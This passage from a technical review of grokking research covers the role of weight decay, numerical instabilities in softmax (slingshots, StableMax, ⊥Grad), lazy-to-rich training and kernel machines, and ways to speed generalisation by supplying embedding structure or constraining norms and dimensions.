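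At weak decay, the boundary between memorising and grokking lay near ηλ = 0.00011. The networks needed enough time for an idle weight to shrink about 14-fold, or by e^2.6, where 2.6 is ηλ multiplied by the 24,000 training steps. Longer training should move the boundary towards weaker decay. Within the grokking region, the step at which held-out accuracy first reached 10% was also roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ).

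The team estimated that strong decay stopped networks from generalising above λ = 0.00070 and from fitting their training data above λ = 0.00084. In the theory, these limits depend only on λ, because they come from the balance between the loss and the penalty, and the learning rate only affects how fast a network approaches that balance. Training for more steps therefore cannot help a network with too much decay. Some networks beyond the limits fitted their data briefly and then lost the fit. In one, training accuracy peaked at 95% and ended at 20%.

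The critical value of 0.00070 is less certain than it looks, because the team obtained it by fitting their equation to the observed boundary and it matches the largest λ in the fit. The fitted values also imply that the pattern's strength has to grow by only 0.03% before the network generalises, too small a change to look like a network rebuilding its features. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that these values do not measure the features. The grid is therefore better evidence for the predicted shape of the boundaries than for the mechanism behind them.

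A second grid of 1,890 transformers gave similar results, even though transformers are not homogeneous. The networks that grokked typically reached 80% held-out accuracy when ηλ times the number of steps was about 0.9.

Pracher and colleagues derive the inverse-product law from changing features, but Kim's linear model also obeys it with fixed features. As Pracher and colleagues point out, the timing alone does not show that a network is learning features.

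### Comparing λ between studies

The useful values of λ in these sweeps differ by a factor of thousands. Truong and colleagues got their fastest results at λ = 1, which is more than 1,000 times the value at which Pracher and colleagues' networks stopped fitting. When Truong and colleagues kept λ = 1 and η = 0.001 but replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent, none of the five networks fitted its data, and their squared norms fell to about 0.0001 or less.

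AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size, so even a small gradient produces a step of about η, which can offset strong decay. Plain gradient descent takes a step in proportion to the gradient, so the weights shrink once the gradient is smaller than λ times the weights. Wang and colleagues found that Adam with an L2 penalty needs yet another range of λ.

The effect of a given weight decay also depends on whether the loss is averaged or summed. Pracher and colleagues averaged the squared error over 368 training cells and 23 outputs, which makes the gradient thousands of times smaller than summing would. On the rescaled measure λ′, their critical decay of 0.00070 is about 3. Under AdamW, averaging has almost no effect, because the optimizer divides the gradient by its typical size, and multiplying the loss by a constant scales both equally.

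A fairer comparison uses the fraction by which a weight with no loss gradient shrinks at each step, including Kim's factor of 1/(1 − β) when momentum acts on an L2 penalty.

| Study and optimiser | λ | Shrinkage per step | Steps to generalise | Shrinkage × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, AdamW | 1 | 0.1% | 2,100 | 2.1 |
| Truong and colleagues, AdamW | 0.1 | 0.01% | 12,700 | 1.3 |
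| Kim, momentum with L2 penalty | 0.0003 | 0.06% | 10,500 | 6.3 |
| Pracher and colleagues, plain gradient descent | 0.00012 | 0.028% | 8,300 | 2.3 |

The values of λ in the table differ by a factor of more than 8,000, but the products in the last column differ by a factor of only five. The match is rough because the thresholds for generalising vary from 90% to 99%. The product also depends heavily on the amount of data. In Howe's ordinary networks, which trained on 30% of the table with AdamW at λ = 1, it was about 20. Shrinkage per step is therefore useful for comparing how fast different optimisers apply decay, but using it to predict the time to generalise on a new task requires at least one calibration run.

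## Training with no weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay (λ = 0), but others never do. Power and colleagues' division run generalised without it after about a million steps, while Nanda and colleagues' transformer did not generalise at all. Shrinking weights therefore cannot explain why the division run generalised, but any explanation that leaves out weight decay has to account for the transformer's failure. Much of the difference between these results comes from the choice of loss function and how computers round numbers.

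### Slingshots

An instability in Adam was an early candidate to replace weight decay. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained nearly the same transformer as Power and colleagues on division modulo 97 with λ = 0, and tracked the norm of its last matrix. The network had fitted its training cells by about step 300. The norm then grew quickly until the training loss spiked and the network got some training cells wrong again. After the spike, the norm levelled off. This cycle, which they named a slingshot, repeated many times. The network's internal features barely changed while the norm was growing but changed rapidly at the spike, and held-out accuracy tended to jump at about the same time.

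The team then varied ε, the small constant in Adam's update, η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε). With a smaller ε, slingshots were more frequent and the network grokked earlier. With ε = 0.00001 there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. Gradient descent with momentum, which does not divide by √v̂, produced neither slingshots nor generalisation in 1.5 million steps.

This does not prove that the spikes cause generalisation, because ε also limits how far the weights can move when gradients are tiny. Once √v̂ is far below ε, the update shrinks to about η · m̂ / ε and the weights barely move. The networks with large ε may have failed for that reason alone.

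Models could also generalize without slingshots. As Thilak and colleagues strengthened weight decay, the slingshots disappeared and held-out accuracy rose much sooner. Keeping the last layer's weights and inputs at a fixed norm worked too, so the team suggested that what matters may be preventing norms from growing uncontrollably.

### A loss that rounds to zero

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a reason why many networks stop learning without weight decay. The cross-entropy loss on a training cell depends on how far the correct logit z_c exceeds the wrong ones taken together:

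m = z_c − log Σ_{j≠c} exp(zⱼ)

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers have 24 significant binary digits. When m passes 24 ln 2, or about 16.6, e^(−m) is so small that adding it to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient on the correct logit. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. If all 112 wrong answers modulo 113 have equal logits, the collapse happens when the correct logit exceeds each of them by about 21.

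The team trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, with λ = 0. When trained on 40% of the table, the network never did better than chance on the held-out cells. With larger training sets, held-out accuracy began to rise, then stopped when a large share of the training cells had collapsed. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers delayed the collapse and let accuracy rise further, while 16-bit numbers made the collapse happen sooner.

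Collapse leaves small gradients on the wrong logits, so the team tested whether losing the correct logit's gradient is enough to stop learning. At epoch 6,000, they cut off the gradients from the correct logits in a network that was partway through generalising, and its held-out accuracy stopped improving.

The logits become this large because scaling up the weights keeps lowering the loss even after the model gets every training answer right. Prieto and colleagues found that once the model had fit the training data, the updates pointed increasingly in the direction of the existing weights. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the two reached 0.9, where 1 would mean that the updates only scaled the weights.

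Networks reach this stage early because the tables are easy to memorise. When the team replaced the 113 separate input symbols with random 14-digit binary codes, training and held-out accuracy rose together without regularisation. The codes contain no information about numerical order, so the team attribute the improvement to the data being harder to memorise.

### Two remedies

The first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

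s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0

s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

The probability of answer k is then s(zₖ) / Σⱼ s(zⱼ). With three possible answers and logits of 10, −10 and −10, where the first answer is correct, the results are:

| | Exact softmax | 32-bit softmax | StableMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.999999996 | 1 | 0.984 |
| Loss | 0.000000004 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Gradient on the correct logit | −0.000000004 | 0 | −0.0015 |

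The network that had been stuck at chance on 40% of the table grokked with StableMax and no weight decay. Its weight norm rose substantially as it did, which shows that a network can generalise late without its norm falling. The output weights also concentrated on a few frequencies, as in networks trained with weight decay, although the team call this check superficial.

The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights θ:

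g⊥ = g − ((θ · g) / (θ · θ)) θ

If θ = (3, 4) and g = (−2, −1), the formula gives g⊥ = (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to θ. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113, with λ = 0, reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps without first overfitting. On modular addition, ⊥Grad also beat the best of several weight decay strengths.

Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay had kept the logits small enough to avoid rounding errors and had counteracted the tendency to merely scale up the weights. At first, larger logits reduce the cross-entropy loss by more than they increase the weight-decay penalty, so the network keeps scaling up its memorised answers. Once the two effects balance, it can make progress only by changing the direction of its weights. On this account, generalisation is late because the network spends the early steps scaling up its weights.

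⊥Grad is weaker evidence against the weight-norm explanation than it appears. Under plain gradient descent, a small step at right angles to the weights hardly changes their norm, so ⊥Grad works much like the experiments that held the norm fixed. StableMax separates the two explanations better because the norm rises during training. But StableMax also changes the loss, giving confident answers a far larger gradient than an exact softmax would.

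### The cause of the slingshots

Rounding also explains the slingshots. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed them in *Grokking or Glitching?* by switching only the loss calculation to 64-bit numbers. In exact arithmetic, the gradients on the logits add up to zero. After collapse, the correct logit has no gradient while training still pushes the wrong ones down, so the average of the output weights drifts. This drift and the average of the features feeding the last layer reinforce each other and grow exponentially.

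Eventually the margins of some training cells fall back below the threshold and their gradients return. By then √v̂ is almost zero, so Adam takes a large step even though the gradient is small. For a typical spike, Liu, Cao and colleagues calculated an update of 0.0004 per weight and measured the same value, about 40 times the update just before the spike. On modular division, held-out accuracy rose with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps.

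The spikes can also do damage. Standard software computes the gradient on the correct logit as 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1, which rounds to zero. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, avoid this rounding by computing the same quantity as −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)). This repair removed the slingshots without changing the loss function.

Without weight decay, a network learning a² + b² modulo 97 reached 61% held-out accuracy before a spike cut it to 23%. With the repaired loss, the same network reached 85%. A transformer with λ = 1 learning addition modulo 31 grokked faster with the repaired loss, and its average final accuracy was 100%, compared with 94% without it. Barron and colleagues suggest that slingshots help mainly when a network has layer normalisation before its output and no weight decay. In that case, a spike enlarges the weights but not the logits,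 so later steps are smaller relative to the weights, as they would be with a lower learning rate.

They also worked out how weight decay limits the margin under AdamW. At equilibrium,

g/(|g| + ε) = −λθ

for every weight. When g is tiny, this requires |g| ≈ ελ|θ|. The gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−m), so m settles near ln(1/ε), or 18.4 at the usual ε of 0.00000001. This is just above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6, so even a network with strong weight decay can run into rounding errors. Without decay, nothing balances the gradient and the margin keeps rising.

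Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic probably doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' network failed without weight decay, since Barron and colleagues list them among those who had already switched to 64-bit numbers. Rounding could still be the cause, because 64-bit numbers only raise the threshold to 36.7, and Prieto and colleagues' network still failed with them when trained on 40% of the table.

Plain gradient descent would be slow even with exact arithmetic, because its steps shrink with the gradient. Liu, Cao and colleagues cite an estimate by Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues that grokking with cross-entropy and no weight decay would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Adam avoids most of this slowdown by normalising its steps.

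### Squared error and slow features

Networks trained on squared error have less trouble without weight decay. Each logit has a fixed target, so the loss eventually rises if the logits keep growing. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with this loss and λ = 0. The network grokked while its weight norm rose. They also produced grokking on another task with plain gradient descent, so grokking requires neither falling weight norms nor Adam's slingshots.

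They attribute the delay to a late move from lazy to rich training, in which the features change. To analyse this, they used a task with D random inputs and the target y = ½(β · x)², where β is a fixed direction. The network is

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (c/2)h²

A network that keeps its initial features needs about D²/(2c) examples to learn this target, while one that can turn its weights towards β needs on the order of D. For D = 100 and c = 0.5, these are 10,000 examples and, ignoring constants, roughly 100. With a training set between these two sizes, a network can fit its data early and generalise later, once its weights have turned towards β.

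The factor α controls how soon the features change. If α is large, the network can fit the data with tiny changes to its weights, so the features hardly change. Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small α removed it. Kumar and colleagues report that tuning α also eliminated grokking in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) shows why α is hard to interpret in transformers. Under squared error, the gradient grows roughly as α², so Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² to keep the steps comparable. Under cross-entropy the gradient grows more slowly, and AdamW largely cancels the gradient's size anyway. Dividing the learning rate by α² then makes every step smaller and weakens weight decay by the same factor. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, raising α from 1 to 10 would increase the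 halving time of an idle weight from 693 steps to about 69,300.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto found that a larger α made their transformer grok later under this scaling, but a smaller α made it grok later when they kept the learning rate fixed. They also found that the features changed throughout training, which does not fit a long lazy phase followed by a rich one. This weakens the case for extending the lazy-to-rich account to transformers, but it does not weaken Kumar and colleagues' results with squared error.

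Prieto and colleagues found that changing α could alter the delay in networks that already generalise without weight decay, but no value of α produced grokking with cross-entropy or in deeper networks. According to Boursier and colleagues, the move from lazy to rich training tends to come much later and less sharply without weight decay.

### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced a similar late rise in accuracy with no neural network, gradient descent or weight decay. They used a kernel machine, which answers a new cell by comparing it with every training cell. Each cell (a, b) is a vector x of 2p numbers, all zero except for a 1 marking a and another marking b. The similarity of two cells is

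k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²

where M is a matrix that determines which features count. The method, called a recursive feature machine, repeats two steps:

1. Solve for the weights on the training cells that reproduce all the training answers exactly.
2. Measure how sensitive the outputs are to each combination of inputs, averaged over the training cells, and use the square root of the resulting matrix as the new M.

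M starts as the identity matrix, so at first two cells are similar only if they share an input in the same position. This similarity gives no information about their sums. With modulus 61, held-out accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. The training loss was zero in every round, so it did not indicate that accuracy was about to rise.

M had meanwhile been developing a block-circulant structure:

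M = [A, Cᵀ; C, A]

In the block C, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, so an entry depends only on the difference between its row and column. Comparing the cells (a, b) and (a′, b′) involves the entries of C for a − b′ and a′ − b. These are the same entry exactly when a + b = a′ + b′, so the machine can detect cells with equal sums. For multiplication and division, the pattern appeared after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the symbols. They also give theoretical evidence that these features lead the machine to compute with waves, as neural networks do.

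The structure built up steadily from the first rounds, long before accuracy or held-out loss changed. This supports the view that generalisation comes from learning the right features. However, the method still favours small solutions, because the exact solution in step 1 has the smallest kernel norm of all the functions the kernel can represent that fit the training cells. The experiment shows that weight decay is not always required, but it does not rule out a role for small norms.

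### A delay set by a weak signal

In Gning and Dohmatob's simple model, weight decay makes generalisation later. The task is to predict a label y of 1 or −1 from one useful feature, sy, and d noise features z. The signal strength s is small. The model's output is

f = uv · sy + w · z

and θ = suv measures how much it uses the useful feature. The weights on the noise quickly settle at values that fit the training labels as well as they can. For weak decay and equal starting values of u and v, θ then follows approximately

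dθ/dt = 2θ(sq(1 − θ) − λ)

where q is the share of the labels that the noise cannot fit, about 1 − d/n for n examples. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q is about 0.1.

Without weight decay (λ = 0), θ grows towards 1 on a time scale of 1/(sq), so a weak signal alone delays generalisation. Weight decay slows this growth and lowers the final value of θ to 1 − λ/(sq). If s = 0.01, the final value is 0.9 for λ = 0.0001 and zero for λ = 0.001. Gning and Dohmatob confirmed in simulations that the model does not generalise at λ = 0.001.

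The model also fails if there are more noise features than examples. The noise features can then fit every label, so q is zero and no error remains to drive learning of the useful feature. In this model, the useful feature is present in the input from the start, whereas a network learning modular addition has to construct its features. So although the model shows that a delay can arise without weight decay, the delay in modular addition may have a different cause.

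### What remains of the claim

"Weight decay causes grokking" could mean that weight decay causes the delay or that it causes the eventual generalisation. Weight decay is not needed for the delay, which also occurs at λ = 0 with squared error, with StableMax and in Gning and Dohmatob's model. In the usual arithmetic experiments, moderate weight decay shortens the delay.

Networks can generalise without weight decay, but in every such case something else keeps the features changing after the network has fitted the data. For networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy on a small part of the table, weight decay is still the most dependable way to keep the features changing.

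Weight decay also does more than prevent rounding errors. In Truong and colleagues' sweep, the grokking delay was roughly proportional to 1/λ between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. If weight decay only prevented rounding errors, any λ strong enough to do so should work about equally fast. Weight decay therefore controls how quickly such networks grok, even though other networks can grok without it.

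## Supplying the embedding structure from outside

If networks generalise late because their embeddings take a long time to become ordered, supplying the order should shorten the delay. Researchers have tested this by building the order into the inputs, and by adding a training objective that rewards it.

### Numbers instead of symbols

AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, trained a two-layer network on arithmetic modulo 97 using raw integers, so the input for 5 was the number 5 itself. Training and held-out accuracy rose together on addition, but the network never generalised on multiplication. When the inputs were arbitrary symbols with learned embeddings, the network generalised on both tasks, but only after a delay.

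Raw integers supply the number line that a network given symbols has to construct. One layer of weights can add the two inputs. The answer then depends only on their total, with a single jump where the total reaches 97. A held-out sum therefore usually lies between training sums with similar answers.

The same number line is misleading for multiplication. Modulo 97, the products 48 × 50, 49 × 50 and 50 × 50 are 72, 25 and 75. The order that suits multiplication comes from repeatedly multiplying by a fixed number. Modulo 7, starting at 1 and multiplying by 3 each time gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. If we count positions from zero, multiplying two numbers adds their positions. For example, 2 and 6 are at positions 2 and 3, and their product, 5, is at position 5. Learned embeddings can settle into either order because the symbols start without one.

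Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, compared four ways of writing the inputs for addition modulo 113, with a quarter of the table for training:

- A separate input for each number, which contains no information about order.
- The number's binary digits.
- The number's position on seven circles, given by cosines and sines at seven frequencies.
- A vector from an OpenAI model that represents text as numbers.

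With the circles, the network generalised as soon as it had fitted its training data. Binary digits also gave steady progress. The separate inputs and the text vectors both led to a long delay followed by a sharp rise, so the general knowledge about integers that a language model picks up was not enough to prevent the delay.

The team tuned the learning rate, weight decay and starting weights for each encoding, so the delays were not simply due to bad settings. But the best weight decay ranged from 0.1 for the circles to 5 for the separate inputs, so the comparison does not show the effect of the encoding alone at a fixed weight decay.

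It is less clear why binary digits help. Xu and colleagues credit the information the digits contain about the order of the numbers. But Prieto and colleagues removed the delay with random binary codes, which contain no such information, and attributed this to the data being harder to memorise. However, binary digits did not remove the sharp transition for multiplication in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the match between code and task also matters.

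### Copying embeddings from a smaller network

To write the inputs as circles, the experimenter has to know the solution in advance. Xu and colleagues' method, GrokTransfer, gets the order from the training data instead:

1. Train a small, weak network on the same data until its held-out accuracy is well above chance.
2. Copy its embeddings into a matrix A, and multiply them by a random matrix B to get embeddings of the size the larger network needs.
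3. Train the larger network with E = AB as its embeddings, adjusting both A and B.

For addition modulo 113, the weak network had only four numbers per embedding and 16 hidden units. The larger network's embeddings had 128 coordinates, so A was a 113 × 4 matrix and B was a 4 × 128 matrix. The larger network's embeddings could therefore vary in only four independent directions, which is enough for two circles.

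With these embeddings, a three-layer network learned modular addition and multiplication with almost no delay. Xu and colleagues also took the embeddings from a weak network that had just reached 30% held-out accuracy and used them in a different type of network, an eight-layer transformer, which then generalised with little delay. Training the weak network took 2.8 seconds and the transformer 71 seconds, compared with 393 seconds for a transformer trained from scratch. In a smaller transformer, the gap between 95% training accuracy and 95% held-out accuracy was 46 epochs with the transferred embeddings and 1,119 with Grokfast, a method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient.

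GrokTransfer still requires grokking, but in a smaller, weak network that takes less compute to train. The team copied the weak network's embeddings at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000, and found that the larger network did better the more accurate the weak network was at the time. Embeddings copied before the weak network had grokked did not let the larger one generalise well. All eight transfers restricted the embeddings to four directions, so this restriction alone cannot explain the benefit, which depended on what the weak network had learned.

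That knowledge may not have to come from the embeddings. AlquBoj and colleagues mention preliminary trials in which copying other layers seemed to help similarly.

### Three hidden units and an XOR task

Xu and colleagues also proved that transferred embeddings can remove the delay in a task that doesn't use arithmetic tables. Each input is a list of d numbers. The first two, x₁ and x₂, are each randomly 1 or −1, and the label is their product. The rest are noise, each either ε or −ε.

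In the team's experiment, d was 80,000, ε was 0.05 and there were 400 training examples. The noise values are individually small, but together they have about 100 times the squared length of the two useful numbers, so a network can tell the training examples apart by their noise. A network with 2,048 hidden units fitted its training data by epoch 5 and began to generalise around epoch 80.

The weak network had three hidden units. The team proved that no network of this type with three units can get more than 75% of new examples right, and theirs reached about that level. Its units had learned the directions (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), with little weight on the noise. Ignoring the noise, these directions turn each input into three numbers:

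| x₁, x₂ | Label | Transferred representation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | (0, 0, −2) |
| −1, −1 | 1 | (0, 0, 2) |
| −1, 1 | −1 | (2, −2, 0) |
| 1, −1 | −1 | (−2, 2, 0) |

The four cases are now well separated, so a larger network that receives this representation can classify all of them, although the weak one could not. By the theorem, with n training examples, a single step of gradient descent fits the larger network to every training example with probability at least 1 − O(1/n²). Its error rate on new examples is then at most exp(−c log² n) for some constant c.

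The theorem assumes that the noise is small enough, that the network has at least 2 log³ n hidden units, and that the step size suits the starting weights. It also assumes that the weak network has found three of the four useful directions and mostly ignores the noise. The team observed this in experiments but did not prove it. The theorem therefore shows that good features can remove the delay, but not how the weak network finds them.

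The weak network does not help the larger one if it is too weak. When it had a single hidden unit, it passed on only one number per example, and the examples on each side of zero included both labels, so the larger network could not separate them.

### Embeddings that learn too slowly

Instead of supplying ordered embeddings, an experimenter can help the network order its own. AlquBoj and colleagues argue that embeddings lag behind the other weights partly because each one receives a gradient only when its symbol is in the current batch. When a symbol is absent, only weight decay acts on its embedding e. If the symbol appears in a fraction q of batches, and g is its gradient when it does, the average change in e per step under plain gradient descent is

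−ηλe − ηqg

For a constant gradient, the embedding settles at −qg/λ. The paper's formula has an extra factor of η, which cancels when one solves the equation. A rare symbol's embedding gets the full decay but only part of the gradient, so it ends up smaller.

This should matter mainly with small batches. A batch of 64 random cells from a table modulo 97 has 128 inputs and misses any given symbol about 27% of the time. With 512 cells, this happens in about one batch in 40,000.

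AlquBoj and colleagues' results fit this estimate. They trained networks on 30% of the table, choosing the cells at random, spreading them evenly over the symbols, or favouring some symbols. With small batches, networks generalised faster from the even spread than from the random choice, but the advantage shrank as batches approached 512 cells. Networks trained on the skewed selection fitted their data but generalised poorly. This poor generalisation may have another cause, since a skewed training set contains less information about the rarer symbols, however often the network sees them.

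Missing symbols cannot be the general cause of grokking, because Nanda and colleagues' network grokked even though every training step used the whole training set.

The team's other remedy is a higher learning rate for the embeddings. They argue that the embeddings E and the first layer's weights W change at similar rates when

η_E / η_W ∝ (σ_E / σ_W) · (f_W / f_E)

where σ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector and f is how often its weights receive a gradient. In practice they set the ratio to 10. This made networks grok sooner on all four datasets they tried, while much smaller ratios slowed learning and much larger ones made it unstable.

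The formula balances the sizes of the gradients, but the networks used Adam, which already divides each gradient by its typical size, so the experiments are better evidence than the derivation. Their results agree with those from Liu and colleagues' toy network, which did best when its embeddings learned somewhat faster than its decoder. AlquBoj and colleagues tested only simple networks, not transformers.

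### Grouping cells by their answers

Copied embeddings carry many properties of the network they came from, including their size and number of dimensions. Howe designed a more controlled test that keeps the form of the intervention fixed and changes only its content. The test used the transformers described earlier, which learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the table.

Howe added an auxiliary loss that sorts the training cells into groups and rewards the network for representing cells in the same group similarly. It acts on the vector just before the last matrix, which it maps to 64 numbers and rescales to length 1. If zᵢ is the result for cell i, the auxiliary loss for that cell is the average, over the other cells j in its group, of

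−log [ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / 0.1) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / 0.1) ]

where k runs over all training cells except i. The loss falls as cells in the same group come to point in similar directions and other cells point elsewhere. Howe multiplied the total by a strength s and added it to the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

The experiment compared three groupings. The true one groups cells by their sum modulo 97, so 90 + 10 goes with 1 + 2. The related but wrong one groups them by the difference a − b modulo 97, so 90 + 10 goes with 81 + 1. The random one has groups of the same sizes as the true one but follows no rule, so the network can satisfy it only by memorising. Runs lasted up to 50,000 steps. The table compares each run's time to generalise with that of an ordinary network that had the same starting weights and training cells.

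| Grouping | Strength s | Runs that generalised | Median time relative to ordinary run | Fastest run (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 10 of 10 | 1 | 5,500 |
| true | 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 1.17 | 5,100 |
| true | 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 1.22 | 2,850 |
| true | 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 2,000 |
| related but wrong | all | 14 of 15 | 1.25 | 12,950 |
| random | all | 0 of 20 | at least 2.2 | – |

In total, 22 of 30 networks generalised with the true grouping, 14 of 15 with the wrong one and none of 20 with the random one. The loss had the same form in every case, so the content of the grouping matters. Howe explains the success of the wrong grouping by noting that a network can compute a − b from the same waves as a + b, changing only how it combines them.

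The speed-ups are less impressive. In the best case, the true grouping made a network generalise 2.75 times as fast, but the median speed-up showed an improvement only at the highest strength. Even at that strength, the median time to generalise was longer than for ordinary networks, at 24,400 steps compared with 19,950. Six of the ten networks generalised sooner than their ordinary counterparts, while two had not generalised when training ended. Grokfast was more dependable and sped up all five networks on which Howe tried it.

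Howe concludes that the delay is the time a network takes to form the right structure. The random grouping supports this only indirectly. It shows that requiring a network to memorise can prevent it from generalising, but this may not be what delays an ordinary network. The true grouping also made generalisation less reliable, since every ordinary network generalised.

### Which groupings work

Howe's account predicts that a grouping can follow a simple rule and still not help, if it needs features that do not suit addition. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) tested such a grouping in a follow-up with 188 new runs. The grouping put two cells together if their first inputs fell in the same band of ten and their second inputs did too, so 31 + 47 joined 38 + 42. A few waves of the kind a network uses for addition describe these bands badly, and only one of 15 networks generalised.

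Another grouping paired each cell with its mirror image, such as 5 + 8 and 8 + 5, and used no answers. Only 31% of the training cells had a mirror image in the training set, yet all 15 networks generalised, at a median of 2.7 times the ordinary speed. Both results are better than those for the true grouping. Howe suggests that having few pairs gives the network correct guidance with less pressure on its weights. The experimenter still has to know that order doesn't matter in addition, but not any of the sums.

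The auxiliary loss was also more useful when it was brief. With the true grouping at s = 1:

| When the auxiliary loss was active | Runs that generalised | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| throughout | 8 of 10 | 1.25 |
| steps 0–2,000 | 10 of 10 | 2.7 |
| steps 2,000–4,000 | 10 of 10 | 2.1 |
| steps 2,000–10,000 | 10 of 10 | 1.9 |

Applying the auxiliary loss early in training was enough to guide the network toward generalization, but continuing to apply it did harm because of its main side effect.

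### Separating the grouping from the weight norm

In Howe's original runs, the auxiliary loss raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. The clamp experiments by Truong and colleagues showed that a high norm slows generalisation, so this increase counteracted any speed-up from the grouping.

To test whether the norm caused the speed-ups, Howe recorded it at every step of 15 runs with the true grouping, then imposed the same values on ordinary networks. None of the ordinary networks generalised, even when the recorded norms came from a run that had generalised quickly. The true grouping therefore let networks generalise at norms where ordinary training failed.

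The control matched the norm but not the size of the logits. Ordinary networks at these norms produced very large logits and gave their training answers probabilities above 0.99, whereas the auxiliary loss kept typical probabilities at about 0.6–0.7. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from smaller logits. But small logits were not enough on their own, because the random grouping also kept them small and none of those networks generalised.

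Howe then kept the true grouping and limited the rise in norm in several ways, all at s = 1.

| Change | Typical norm | Runs that generalised | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 121 | 8 of 10 | 1.25 |
| auxiliary loss fades out by step 10,000 | 120 | 10 of 10 | 1.7 |
| auxiliary loss weakens as the norm rises | 57 | 10 of 10 | 2.8 |
| norm follows that of the ordinary run | 56 | 10 of 10 | 6.6 |
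| norm held at 45 | 45 | 10 of 10 | 8.6 |

The 8.6-fold speed-up thus came from networks that had both a fixed norm and the true grouping. The table does not separate their contributions. Two rows with nearly the same norm differ more than twofold in speed, so the level of the norm does not fully explain the differences in speed.

Howe's follow-up separated the effects of the norm clamp and the grouping by training networks with and without the grouping at fixed norms from 35 to 70. At a norm of about 45, networks without the grouping generalised as fast as those with it. Above that, raising the norm by 10 slowed networks without the grouping about 31-fold, but slowed those with it only 1.22-fold. Below about 40, networks without the grouping generalised within hundreds of steps, while those with it stalled. Howe therefore corrected the earlier emphasis and attributed the speed at the best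 norm to the clamp.

These figures come from three runs per norm, but they limit what we can conclude from the auxiliary loss. Supplying the right structure makes a network far less sensitive to large weights, but a low norm alone shortened the delay at least as much. Small weights may still work by letting the waves form sooner, in which case the wave structure would still be the immediate cause of generalisation.

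The main pattern also held for multiplication modulo 97. All five networks with the true grouping and a fixed norm generalised, at a median of 9.8 times the ordinary speed, while none of the five with the random grouping did.

### Geometry without task information

A network can also generalise sooner when the experimenter constrains the shape of its internal vectors without revealing anything about the task. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, penalised networks for using too many dimensions. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the variances of a layer's vectors along their principal directions. The effective number of dimensions is

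D = (Σᵢ μᵢ)² / Σᵢ μᵢ²

which equals k if the variance is spread evenly over k directions. The penalty is the sum of all the variances after the first d*, where d* is a target number of dimensions. It started only after the network had trained normally for a while, usually 2,000 steps in simple networks and 1,000 in transformers. These are the mean times to generalise with 30% of each table for training:

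| Task | Simple network, without → with penalty | Transformer, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| addition modulo 97 | 362,100 → 6,900 (52 times faster) | 66,400 → 33,000 (2.0) |
| division modulo 97 | 330,900 → 8,400 (39) | 89,400 → 48,700 (1.8) |
| permutations of five objects | 300,200 → 12,800 (23) | 72,600 → 48,900 (1.5) |

The 52-fold speed-up is partly due to how slow the ordinary network was. It trained with λ = 0.1, and stronger decay might have narrowed the gap. The transformers, which were faster to begin with, gained much less.

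Kazanskii found that targets of 16 to 64 dimensions worked well in layers of 128 units, while targets of eight or fewer made generalisation slower and more erratic. Starting the penalty at step 500 or 1,000 was worse than waiting until step 2,000–4,000, and too strong a penalty could prevent generalisation. In every run, the effective dimension of the deepest layer halved before the network generalised. In ordinary networks, however, this happened at 15,000–25,000 steps, often hundreds of thousands of steps before generalisation and so too early to be the trigger. The penalty also falls if the variances shrink, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the number of dimensions from the effect of the vectors' size.

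Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, targeted size directly. For an internal vector h with d coordinates, they added a penalty proportional to

(‖h‖ − √d)² / d

where ‖h‖ is the vector's length. A vector of the target length √d costs nothing, and one twice as long costs 1. The aim is the same as that of Prieto and colleagues' ⊥Grad, to make the network change direction instead of merely scaling up, but the penalty acts on internal vectors rather than on weights.

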